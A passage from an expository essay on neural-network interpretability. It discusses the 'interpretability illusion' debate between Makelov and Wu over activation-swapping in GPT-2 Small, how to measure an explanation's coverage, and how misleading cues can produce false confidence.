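| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only neuron 3 normally affects the output, since neuron 2 is always 0. Suppose a researcher replaces the combined activity of neurons 1 and 2 in the first run with their combined activity from the second. This raises their total from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each neuron. Neuron 2 is now 2, and the output counts it twice, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the researcher could easily conclude that it uses neurons 1 and 2 to store the input, when the swap has actually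 activated a route that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the next word should be "Anna", and tried to make the model prefer the repeated name, "Tom", with a swap. Swapping along one direction in a certain layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent on average, measured in log-odds, but swapping the entire layer slightly increased it. If the layer carried the information, one would expect swapping all of it to reduce the preference too.

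To check the direction, they removed the part that the next set of weights ignores and repeated the swap. The effect fell from 47 to 14 percent. They also tested a direction in the model's running state, at a place where an earlier study of the same task suggested the information should be. That direction reduced the preference by 141 percent, and still by 128 percent after the same correction. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the model now prefers the wrong name.

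### Whether the check works

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method of searching for directions, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the supposed illusions are simply facts about how networks spread information over many neurons.

Wu and colleagues' main argument applies Makelov and colleagues' check to neuron 3, the one that actually carries the number. Raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of neuron 3's direction also counts as something the output ignores. Wu and colleagues calculate that without that part, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct explanation.

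This result depends on how the swap is done after the correction. Wu and colleagues use the shortened direction left after the correction, which weakens the swap. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the whole line on which that direction lies. In the three-neuron network, this brings the output all the way to 5, so neuron 3 passes the check. The misleading mixture of neurons 1 and 2 also passes, because the correction leaves the same line in both cases. The small network illustrates how a swap can mislead, but it can't show that the check would catch the problem.

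Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with around 85 percent for swaps in one of their own studies of another model. They think the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that changed answers are too strict a measure, because several parts may each contribute to an answer that none of them could change alone.

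That is a fair point about networks in general, but the direction they considered genuine changed the answer 75 percent of the time, so requiring a changed answer would have led researchers to accept that direction and reject the bad one. The check they proposed also separated the two directions in GPT-2. The dispute is mostly about whether a small, consistent shift in a model's preferences deserves an explanation at all.

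Swaps and removals can also make a part of the network look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers disable a part, other components that are normally inactive sometimes take over, and the network keeps working.

### How much an explanation covers

Brooks considered a program completely understood when every part of it was bound to exactly one correct hypothesis. Nobody has come close to meeting that standard for a large language model. Researchers instead try, in several ways, to measure how much of a network's behaviour or computation an explanation accounts for.

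Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network still worked with only the parts that an explanation mentioned. The researchers who compared the Clock with the Pizza calculated each formula's outputs and checked them against the real ones. Tigges and colleagues put a neuron's simulated activity back into the model and measured the effect.

The percentages from these methods are not comparable because they measure different things. The Pizza formula's 99 percent is for the outputs of a tiny network after the researchers removed all but one circle. Tigges and colleagues' 73 percent, from 2026, measures how well labels can stand in for the strong activations of single neurons in a modern language model. The 95 percent accuracy of their labels comes from an easier test against random text. Jacob Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01 percent for the best models presumably refers to how all the parts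 work together.

An explanation can account for much of a network's behavior and still be wrong. The Clock formula accounted for three quarters of the variation in a network that was evidently doing something else, because the two formulas differ only in how confident the network should be for numbers that are far apart. Many wrong explanations of a network will be wrong in this way, just as "reports the median of the sensor readings" was wrong about a program that first discarded failed readings.

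Brooks's standard is stricter than a measure of coverage in that it requires an explanation for everything in the program, including parts that do no useful work, such as the three idle circles. A measure based on behaviour gives a researcher no reason to mention such parts. But his standard is more lenient about when to accept an explanation, because a programmer binds a hypothesis to some lines whenever they feel satisfied with it, without disabling the lines or predicting an output.

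Requiring each part to have a single explanation is too strict even for code, and may not suit neural networks at all. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If networks are like this, a reader's explanation could be good without being the only one.

### Leads and false confidence

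The best argument for relying on cues is that they give researchers a place to start. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their network had six neurons between its inputs and its output. Nobody can test every possible explanation of a model with billions of parameters. In a model that large, a recognizable pattern saves a great deal of searching, even if it turns out to mean something slightly different from what they expected.

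Several of the cues described here helped researchers find the corrections to them. Researchers found the Pizza because they knew about the Clock and noticed a network that didn't fit it. Yin and Steinhardt could trace function vector heads back to induction heads because they already had a test for induction heads. Makelov and colleagues found their convincing direction by searching in a place that an earlier analysis had identified.

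The argument against relying on cues is that misleading ones looked as convincing as reliable ones. Neuron 221 had a clear meaning in every collection, and the labels for random networks scored well. People who have found a pattern may see no reason to look further, as happened to the developers who mistook `replaceChars` for an ordinary search-and-replace.

An automated search for a direction in a neural network keeps adjusting the direction until it has the desired effect on the model's answers. That effect is then weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because the search would have chosen any direction that produced it. Readers of code rarely have this problem, because a cue such as a swap of two elements was in the program before anyone looked for it.

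A wrong label does little harm if it only sends a researcher to the wrong neuron for an afternoon, but it can do more if someone relies on it to decide what information a model stores or where to edit the model. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit can change a fact in a model's answers by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even if the model never stored the fact at the edited location. Researchers can therefore easily mistake a successful edit for proof that they found where the fact is stored.

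Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. Checking a second collection of text was enough to reveal the problem with neuron 221, and tests on a randomized copy of Pythia showed that a good score proved little. The mistake about the Clock was harder to detect because the Clock explained most of the outputs. Researchers had no reason to look for another algorithm until they found that one of its predictions was wrong.
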